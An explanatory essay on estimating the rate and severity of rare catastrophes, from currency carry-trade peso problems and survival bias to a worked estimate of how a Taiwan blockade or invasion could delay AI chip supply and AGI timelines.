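A high return does not always mean that investors fear an enormous loss. In the carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate, as people did before 1976 when they borrowed dollars and lent pesos. In *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008) asked what kind of rare event could justify the trade's profits.

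They compared the ordinary trade with a hedged version, in which the investor also buys currency options that limit the loss. Using six currencies from 1987 to early 2009, the ordinary trade earned 3.0% a year and the hedged trade 1.6%. Suppose a rare bad state has probability p each month, and a dollar is worth w times as much to investors in that state as in normal times. The profit is fair compensation for the risk if

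(1 − p) · (average profit in normal months) = p · w · (loss in the bad state).

The same equation holds for the hedged trade, and there the loss in the bad state is known from option prices, at about 1.05% on average. Because p and w are the same in both equations, dividing one by the other removes them:

loss in the ordinary trade = 1.05% × 0.25% / 0.13% ≈ 2%,

where 0.25% and 0.13% are the monthly profits of the two trades.

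A loss of 2% in a month is only about 1.25 standard deviations below the average profit, whereas the peso lost more than a third of its value. For such a modest loss to justify the profits, it must come at a very bad time for investors. Burnside and colleagues took the chance of the bad state, 1.4% a year, from a study of consumption disasters and calculated a w of 106, with a standard error of 38. Another set of option prices gave a larger loss of 3.3–3.8%.

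A similar calculation for American shares gave a loss of 19% and a w of 82. The two values of w are close enough to support the idea that investors in both markets fear the same state. They are much weaker evidence about how likely that state is, because the data determine p and w only in combination. If the bad state had a 14% chance each year instead of 1.4%, w for the carry trade would be about 10. The researchers acknowledge that their method can always find some loss and some w that fit the profits.

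### Records that only survivors keep

An event can also be missing from the data because it destroyed the record. Shareholders in Russia lost everything after the revolution of 1917, and the Shanghai exchange closed in 1949. A database of markets that never closed leaves out both and overstates the return an investor in 1900 could have expected. Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann compared 39 markets between 1921 and 1996. American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for other countries was 0.8%.

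National accounts have similar gaps. Barro's 2006 paper relied on GDP figures from the historian Angus Maddison, who sometimes filled in missing crisis years by interpolating between neighboring years or using data from other countries. Interpolation can turn a collapse and recovery into a smooth line. Barro and Ursua later rebuilt many of the series, and the data now include China, Russia and Turkey, which had some of the largest collapses.

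Haitao Li and Yuewu Xu replied that survival bias cannot explain most of the equity premium. If market closures alone accounted for five percentage points a year of the premium, about 5% of markets would have to close each year with a total loss. Only 0.6% would then last a century, far fewer than actually have.

#### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a related argument about human extinction in 2010. Suppose a catastrophe had a chance P of happening in the past, and humanity had a chance Q of surviving it. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

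PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is 9%. Someone who estimated the risk from such histories would get less than a fifth of the true value. The authors call this effect the anthropic shadow and apply it to hazards such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees that this biases estimates from the historical record. The disagreement is about whether our own survival counts as evidence. Suppose one theory gives a 10% chance per century of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and another gives 50%. If survival counts, one safe century favours the first theory by 0.9 to 0.5, just as a quiet century would for any other event. If we instead take our existence as given, a safe century is certain under both theories, so the record gives no reason to prefer either. The first view is more convincing, because it seems odd to ignore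 survival when one theory made it much more likely than the other. Some evidence is unaffected by this dispute, such as craters on the Moon, which record the rate of impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived.

A war over Taiwan would leave billions of observers, so the anthropic shadow hardly affects estimates of its rate. A milder selection effect does matter for AI. Forecasters extrapolate AI progress because it has been fast for fourteen years, and few people would now be extrapolating a technology that a war had cut off in its third year. A study that looks only at successful technologies will therefore undercount past interruptions.

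### Other ways to estimate the rate

When one record contains no event, a forecaster can look at similar records, ask people who know the case, or infer a rate from prices.

#### Pooling countries

*Disasters Everywhere* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2022) pools data from 17 advanced economies since 1870 to avoid the peso problem. Taken one at a time, the growth records of the United States, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland often give little reason to reject a normal distribution, because these countries avoided the worst effects of the world wars. The pooled data give clear reason to reject it. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, is 3 for a normal distribution but 17 in the pooled data, and it is still 8 when the wars are excluded.

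The same approach works for wars. In an invented example, 20 hostile pairs of states fight 5 wars in 50 years. The pooled rate is 5 wars in 1,000 pair-years, or 0.5% a year, with a 95% interval of about 0.16% to 1.2%. This interval is far narrower than the range from one pair's fourteen quiet years. But, as with pooled tails, it assumes that the records are alike. If one pair is four times as likely to go to war as the average, its true rate of 2% lies outside the interval. A forecaster who doubts that the pairs are alike can keep the pooled rate but give it less weight, for example by using a prior of 1 event in 200 years instead of 5 in 1,000.

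#### Expert forecasts

Experts can take account of facts that a count of past wars leaves out, such as military exercises or a change of leader. But their judgement of rare events is hard to check. It takes several hundred resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster's "1%" events happen 1% or 2% of the time.

Well-informed people also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, was 9%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

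#### Prediction markets

A prediction market combines many opinions and rewards people for being right, but its prices for unlikely events are often too high. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a war begins within three years, and a trader believes the chance is 3%. To bet against it at a price of 10 cents, the trader has to lock up 90 cents for three years to receive 97 cents on average, a return of about 2.5% a year. If government debt pays 4%, the bet is worthwhile only when the price is above about 14 cents, so a price of 14 cents is compatible with a belief of 3%.

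Some platforms pay interest on money in open bets, which removes most of this bias. The wording of the contract also matters, because a market on an invasion may pay nothing after a blockade, even one that stops just as many chips.

#### Option prices and the risk premium

Options on shares trade in much larger amounts, and professional investors have strong reasons to price them carefully. An option that pays out when a chipmaker's shares collapse works like insurance, so its price contains information about the chance of a collapse. But the price does not identify the cause, since the shares could also collapse because demand for AI chips dried up.

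The price also includes a risk premium. A homeowner will pay more for fire insurance than the expected loss, because the money arrives when it is most needed. In the same way, an option that pays out during a war is worth more than its average payout, and whoever sells it wants compensation for losing money at such a bad time. If the true probability is p and a dollar is worth w times as much in a war, the probability implied by the price is

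q = pw / (pw + 1 − p).

Solving for p gives p = q / (q + w(1 − q)). Suppose options imply a 5% chance of war. If investors value money equally in war and peace, the true chance is also 5%. If the war would cut consumption by 30% and γ is 3.5, then w is 3.5 and the true chance is 1.5%. If w is 10, the true chance is 0.5%.

The carry trade is an extreme case. With a w of 106, a bad state with a 0.12% chance each month would appear in prices as an 11% chance.

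The price-implied probability can be too low because traders can overlook a risk, even though interest and risk premiums both tend to push the estimate up. The historian Niall Ferguson found that European bond prices reflected little fear of a major war until the last days of July 1914.

A forecaster can combine these sources by starting with a pooled rate, adjusting it for what experts know about the particular case, and comparing the result with the risk implied by prices, after correcting them for interest and for w over a range of values. If the risk implied by the corrected prices is still several times higher than the forecaster's estimate, traders may know something the forecaster has missed, or w may be larger than assumed.

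## Worked example: sizing an interruption of Taiwan's chip supply

A forecaster can combine a rate, a severity curve and a ceiling into one estimate for Taiwan. The event is a blockade or invasion that cuts off most of the world's new AI chips for months. Severity is the number of years that AI computing power stops growing. If growth only slows, severity is the resulting delay, calculated with the earlier formula for lost supply.

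### What the world would lose

*Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) reported that Taiwan made virtually all of the world's leading AI chips. The common figure of 92% is more exact but less useful, because it is old and covers phone processors as well as AI chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) takes it from industry data for 2019, but Fortune (2023) gave it as TSMC's current share of the most advanced chips. Vision of Humanity, a peace research website, gives it as Taiwan's share of the capacity to make them.

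Some production has moved to Arizona, where TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025, including Nvidia's. But AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and in August 2025 TSMC still had to send the Arizona chips to Taiwan for it. Until that changes, Arizona adds almost nothing to the supply that would survive a blockade. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain any real independence from Taiwan before 2030. In May 2026, the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* still called Taiwan's chip manufacturing unmatched and warned of chokepoints in the supply chain.

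Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect production to shift to them after an invasion, but only over several years, because their plants would have no free capacity and a chip's design needs rework before another company can make the chip. A war would probably disrupt Chinese chip production less, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, but Chinese chips are not very competitive. The calculations below assume that a tenth of the supply of new AI chips survives.

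Chip inventories are the hardest part to measure. Chip companies report them in dollars and count finished chips together with unfinished ones, many of which would be stuck in Taiwan. During the shortage of 2021, American companies that use chips held only about five days' worth. Even a three-month stock of AI chips would shorten the average delay by at most three months.

### The chance of a blockade or an invasion

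If an event has a chance P of happening within T years, the matching constant annual rate is

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T.

A 41% chance over 9.5 years, for example, corresponds to 0.53/9.5, or 5.6% a year.

Two forecasting platforms have run questions directly about Taiwan. One is Metaculus, where people compete mainly for points. Its question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) resolves yes only if there are at least 1,000 Chinese troops on Taiwan's main island. Its question *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) had only 90 forecasters.

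People bet real money on Polymarket. Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) and The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026) recorded its invasion odds in April 2026, when people had traded around $20 million on the question. Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* had attracted only about $23,000. Any blockade counts if it stops normal commercial traffic at Taiwan's main ports or airports for 24 hours.

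In 2021, UnHerd reported that six superforecasters put the chance of a significant conflict within five years at 8–23%.

| Forecast | Event | Made | Period ends | Chance | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median (UnHerd) | conflict with 100 or more deaths | July 2021 | July 2026 | 14% | 3.0% |
| Metaculus | full-scale invasion | about mid-2025 | start of 2030 | 30% | 7.9% |
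| Metaculus | full-scale invasion | about mid-2025 | start of 2035 | 41% | 5.6% |
| Metaculus | full-scale blockade | about mid-2025 | start of 2030 | 40% | 11% |
| Metaculus | full-scale blockade | about mid-2025 | start of 2035 | 70% | 13% |
| Polymarket, via Project Muninn | invasion | 11 April 2026 | end of 2026 | 9% | 13% |
| Polymarket, via The Sharp Take | invasion | late April 2026 | end of 2026 | 7.5% | 11% |
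| Polymarket | blockade of 24 hours or more | undated | end of 2026 | 7% | 7% or more |

The Polymarket rates for an invasion are probably too high. On 11 April, traders gave a 4% chance by the end of June, 7% by the end of September and 9% by the end of December, which correspond to annual rates of 19%, 15% and 13%. The likelier reason that the annual rate is higher over shorter periods is that betting against very unlikely events earns too little to push their prices down far enough, although traders may instead have thought the danger was greatest in spring. US intelligence agencies had reported in March that China had no fixed timeline for an invasion.

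The Metaculus odds have a different problem, which is that they barely changed as the deadlines approached. In May 2023 forecasters gave a 29% chance of an invasion by 2030 and 40% by 2035, and two years later the figures were 30% and 41%. With less time left, these odds implied a higher annual rate, up from 5.2% to 7.9% for the period to 2030. The forecasters may have become more worried, or many of them may not have updated their answers.

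#### Surveys of experts

Surveys often report the share of experts who agree with a statement, not the probability they assign to it. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 people in November and December 2025, and 70% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. If all respondents had the same estimate of that chance, raising it from 45% to 55% could move agreement from none of them to all of them. The trend is more informative. Agreement rose from 50% two years earlier to 65% the next year and then to 70%.

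In December 2025, Lin, Hart and colleagues surveyed 79 former officials and China specialists for *Surveying the Experts* (2026). Asked about the risk of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in the next three years, 41% considered it higher than a year before and 24% considered it lower. Lin, Hart and colleagues also surveyed American and Taiwanese experts, who thought a blockade, or a more limited quarantine of the island, was more likely than an invasion within five years.

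The odds can depend more on how the event is defined than on which experts are asked. Experts consulted by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, gave a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026 at least a 50% chance. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) gave 23% for a Chinese landing on the Pratas Islands, a remote outpost. Either event could happen without delaying any chips.

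Individual predictions have a poor record. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists several, including one from Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, who warned in 2021 of an invasion within two years. In 2023 he again warned that one could happen within two years.

#### Choosing a rate

The annual rate may change over time. The Metaculus odds imply about 8.6% a year for an invasion in 2026 and 2027, but only 3.4% a year from 2030 to 2034. *Where There Is No Will* (Hõbepappel, 2026) argues that purges have left China's top military body with too few leaders to launch an attack soon. It also considers the opposite explanation, that Xi Jinping removed his top general because the general thought an immediate attack infeasible. In the survey of 79 experts, only 13% believed the purges would prevent China from using significant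 force in the next two years.

AI itself could raise the rate. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that if China feared a decisive American lead in AI, it would have more to gain from cutting off Taiwan's chips before production moves elsewhere. An attack could then be most likely in the years when it would cause the longest delay.

This example uses a rate of 4% a year, which lies between the superforecasters' 3.0% and the 5.6% that Metaculus gave for an invasion over the longer period. Long blockades would add to the rate, but some invasions might fail quickly and leave the plants intact. At 4% a year, the chance of at least one interruption in ten years is 33%. A low rate of 1%, close to an estimate based only on the 68 years without major fighting, gives a ten-year chance of 10%. A high rate of 10%, close to the market prices, gives 63%.

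### How long recovery could take

Whoever seized the plants might not be able to run them. TSMC's former chairman Mark Liu said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because the plants depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of chemicals, spare parts and software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list other ways production could stop, including sabotage by either side, engineers refusing to work and equipment being disabled remotely. A blockade could also stop the plants without damaging them, since much of Taiwan's electricity comes from gas that arrives by ship.

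Published recovery times range from 20 months to 15 years, partly because they measure different things. The 20-month figure, which *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites from another report, is the time other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. It is a good guide only if those companies can work normally in the meantime. An expert quoted in Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026) expects alternative arrangements within "a couple of years". The article adds that recovery depends on continued Western investment in other sources of chips.

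In Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*, a researcher in Taiwan warns that one missile strike on the Hsinchu Science Park could make new iPhones unavailable for three years. That strike would damage only one of Taiwan's clusters of chip plants.

The forum post also cites the longest estimate, in which world microprocessor production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. This estimate assumes that Taiwan's whole chip industry is destroyed, including its suppliers and its engineers' skills, and that trillions of dollars are invested to replace it.

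How much these times delay AI depends on whether production outside Taiwan can grow. The table assumes that a tenth of the supply survives and that AI computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year before the shock.

| Recovery time | Delay if surviving supply grows 2.6-fold a year | Delay if surviving supply stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
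| 15 years | 2.4 years | 14 years |

The remaining plants could at first make more AI chips by making fewer phone chips, but that source of growth would run out, and new plants take years to build. They almost certainly couldn't keep up the old growth rate for long.

Estimates of a war's economic damage help to judge how well chipmakers outside Taiwan could grow. One estimate, published by Insurance Journal (2026), is that GDP would fall in the first year of a war by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China, 14.7% in Japan and 23% in South Korea. Samsung makes most of its advanced chips in South Korea, and Japan supplies many of the materials, so a recovery plan that relies on both countries cannot assume their economies would be working normally.

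A blockade would do less damage than a war. Vision of Humanity estimates that it would cost $2.7 trillion and cut world output by 2.8% in the first year, while the Rhodium Group, a research firm, put the cost at $2 trillion, Fortune reported. These figures suggest that money for new plants would be easier to find after a blockade than after a war, but they don't convert into years of delay.

### Three curves for the length of the stop

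Suppose the median severity is one year, so that half of all interruptions stop growth for longer. This figure is a judgement. A blockade could end within months and leave the plants intact, but if the plants were destroyed, the delay would be 1.3 to 2.7 years by the shorter recovery estimates.

Three curves with that median show how much the tail matters. If D is the severity in years, they are:

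- an exponential, P(D > d) = 2^(−d)
- a power law with tail exponent 2, P(D > d) = 0.5/d², for d of at least 0.71
- a power law with tail exponent 1, P(D > d) = 0.5/d, for d of at least 0.5.

| Growth stops for more than | Exponential | Power law, a = 2 | Power law, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 years | 3.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
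| 15 years | 0.003% | 0.2% | 3.3% |

The exponential gives a higher chance than the power law with exponent 2 for stops of between one and about six years. Someone who looked only at five-year delays would therefore think the exponential more pessimistic.

Forecasters cannot use the record of past interruptions to choose between these curves, but they can ask experts how much longer a stop would last if growth had already stopped for five years. Under the exponential, the median remaining wait is one year, the same as at the start. Under the power laws, it is 2.1 years if a is 2 and five years if a is 1. An engineer who expects new plants elsewhere to be nearly ready by then should choose a thinner tail. Someone who thinks a five-year stop would mean that the war was still going on, or that the industry had lost its skills, should choose a heavier one.

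The distributions can also be checked against the 15-year recovery estimate. A forecaster who gives a stop that long even a 1% chance cannot use the exponential, which puts the chance more than 300 times lower. A 1% chance lies between the estimates from the two power laws.

### From a severity to an expected delay

The exponential has a mean of 1.44 years and the power law with exponent 2 has a mean of 1.41. With exponent 1 the mean is infinite, so it needs a ceiling. If all longer stops count as exactly H years, the mean is

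0.5 · (1 + ln(H/0.5)),

which is 2.2 years for a ceiling of 15 years and 2.5 years for a ceiling of 30. Multiplying each mean by the annual rate gives the average delay that each year of exposure adds:

| Annual rate | Exponential | a = 2 | a = 1, ceiling of 15 years | a = 1, ceiling of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 5 days | 8 days | 9 days |
| 4% | 21 days | 21 days | 32 days | 37 days |
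| 10% | 53 days | 52 days | 80 days | 93 days |

The rate affects the average delay most. Going from the lowest rate to the highest multiplies the average delay by ten, while changing the curve multiplies it by at most 1.8. Doubling the ceiling adds only 16%.

The chance of a very long stop depends more on the curve than on the rate. At a rate of 4% a year, the chance of an interruption in the next ten years that stops growth for more than ten years is 0.04% with the exponential, 0.2% with exponent 2 and 2% with exponent 1. That is a fiftyfold range across the curves, compared with about tenfold across the rates.

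Both results depend on the median. If it is two years instead of one, the average delay doubles for the first two curves and rises by about 70% for the third. The chance that a stop lasts more than ten years rises from 0.1% to 3.1% under the exponential, but only from 5% to 10% under the power law with exponent 1. The exponential gives such a low chance with a one-year median mainly because that median is so short. With a two-year median, a stop of more than ten years is more likely under the exponential than under the power law with exponent 2.

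The comparison slightly favours the exponential in one respect. The exponential includes stops of a few days or weeks, whereas the power laws start at about eight and six months. A forecaster who uses a power law should therefore count only interruptions at least as long as that law's minimum when choosing the rate.

### A forecast with explicit odds

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are unusual in including a numerical estimate for war in an AI forecast. Their paper, entered in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, will arrive by 2043. They multiply the chances of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and get 0.4%.

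One step is that no war derails progress. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war delays transformative AGI beyond that year at 75%, which gives a 30% chance of derailment and a 70% chance of avoiding it.

The 40% comes mostly from the risk of conflict over Taiwan. They extended the superforecasters' five-year estimate of 14% to 15 years, which gives 36% (1 − 0.86³ = 0.36). They also used polls in which 6–11% of international relations experts predicted a conflict within a year. Treating those shares as probabilities gave 71% over 15 years, but the share of respondents who predict a conflict is not a probability, either here or in the later surveys. They then leaned toward lower figures because their own lifetimes had been fairly peaceful, and raised the total because they expect progress toward AGI to make war more likely.

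The 40% is easier to defend than the 75%, because a 40% chance over about 19 years is only 2.7% a year, which is below the 4% used above and far below recent market prices.

#### What a yes-or-no answer loses

A war is more likely to push AI past a deadline the closer to the deadline AI would otherwise have arrived. With a median delay of one year, the chance of missing the deadline reaches 75% only if AI would have arrived no more than about five months before it under the exponential distribution, eight months under the power law with exponent 1, or ten months under the power law with exponent 2. With a median delay of five years, these margins grow to between two and four years.

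Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect invasions to cause delays of many years. They also assume that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably arrive near the end of the period. They tell readers who expect it within five or ten years to reduce the odds of derailment substantially. The 75% therefore combines their beliefs about how long the delay would last and when AGI would otherwise have arrived, and a reader cannot separate the two.

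Suppose AI would otherwise arrive at the start of 2030. A war that began before then would have to delay it by 13 years to push it past 2042. The chance of that is 0.01%, 0.3% or 3.8% under the three curves. Asking only whether AI arrives by the end of 2042 therefore makes the war look almost irrelevant, even though it has an even chance of delaying AI by more than a year. A delay from December 2042 to January 2043 would also change the answer in the same way as a 15-year delay.

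A curve for the delay avoids this, because a forecaster can apply it to any expected date and any deadline. The estimate is also easier to update, since someone who now expects AI much sooner than they did in 2023 can keep the curve and change only the date.

#### Events that speed up AI

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the paper includes events that could disrupt AI progress but none that could restore it, such as an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an AI that is superintelligent but expensive, or an economic boom that increases investment in the field. Giving each of these three events a 5% chance raises the estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each a 1% chance raises it to about 3%.

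The commenter also gave the best reply, which is that a helpful event has to do far more to change the outcome if AI is likely to miss the deadline by decades than a harmful one does if AI is barely on schedule. The paper's defenders did not use this argument. One replied that they had not explicitly given helpful events any probability, and that doing so and reaching a much higher number was very reasonable. In another reply, they accepted that their odds of derailment over Taiwan might be too high because they had relied too much on where chip plants are today.

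The objection matters less for the estimate in this example, which gives the delay from one kind of shock, not the date AI arrives. It matters once a forecaster adds the delay to a date. If events that bring AI forward by six months are as common as interruptions in Taiwan, they cancel about a third of the average delay under the exponential. They do much less to offset the longest delays, because no event can bring forward a milestone that is two years away by more than two years, while a war could delay it by ten.

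A war could also speed up AI in some ways, for example if governments responded by spending heavily on military AI. According to the forum post, this is possible but could also lead to attacks on data centers. A forecaster should include both effects when estimating the war's severity, because the extra spending would come only with the loss of chips and so is not an independent event.

### Checklist for judging an estimate

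- **Event:** Would the event in each forecast actually stop the supply of AI chips? A landing on a remote island or a 24-hour blockade probably would not.
- **Rate:** Does each probability have a start date and an end date? Without both, nobody can convert it into an annual rate.
- **Surveys:** Did the experts give probabilities, or did they only agree or disagree with a statement?
- **Surviving supply:** Does the estimate count packaging as well as chip plants, and does it explain how fast production elsewhere could grow?
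- **Tail:** What does the curve imply about a stop that has already lasted five years, and would an engineer find that believable?
- **Ceiling:** If the fitted mean is infinite, what fact sets the limit, and how much does the mean change when the limit doubles?
- **Sensitivity:** Does the estimate show separate results for different rates, medians and curves, for both the average delay and the chance of a very long one?
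- **Deadline:** If the answer is only yes or no, when would AI have arrived without the shock?
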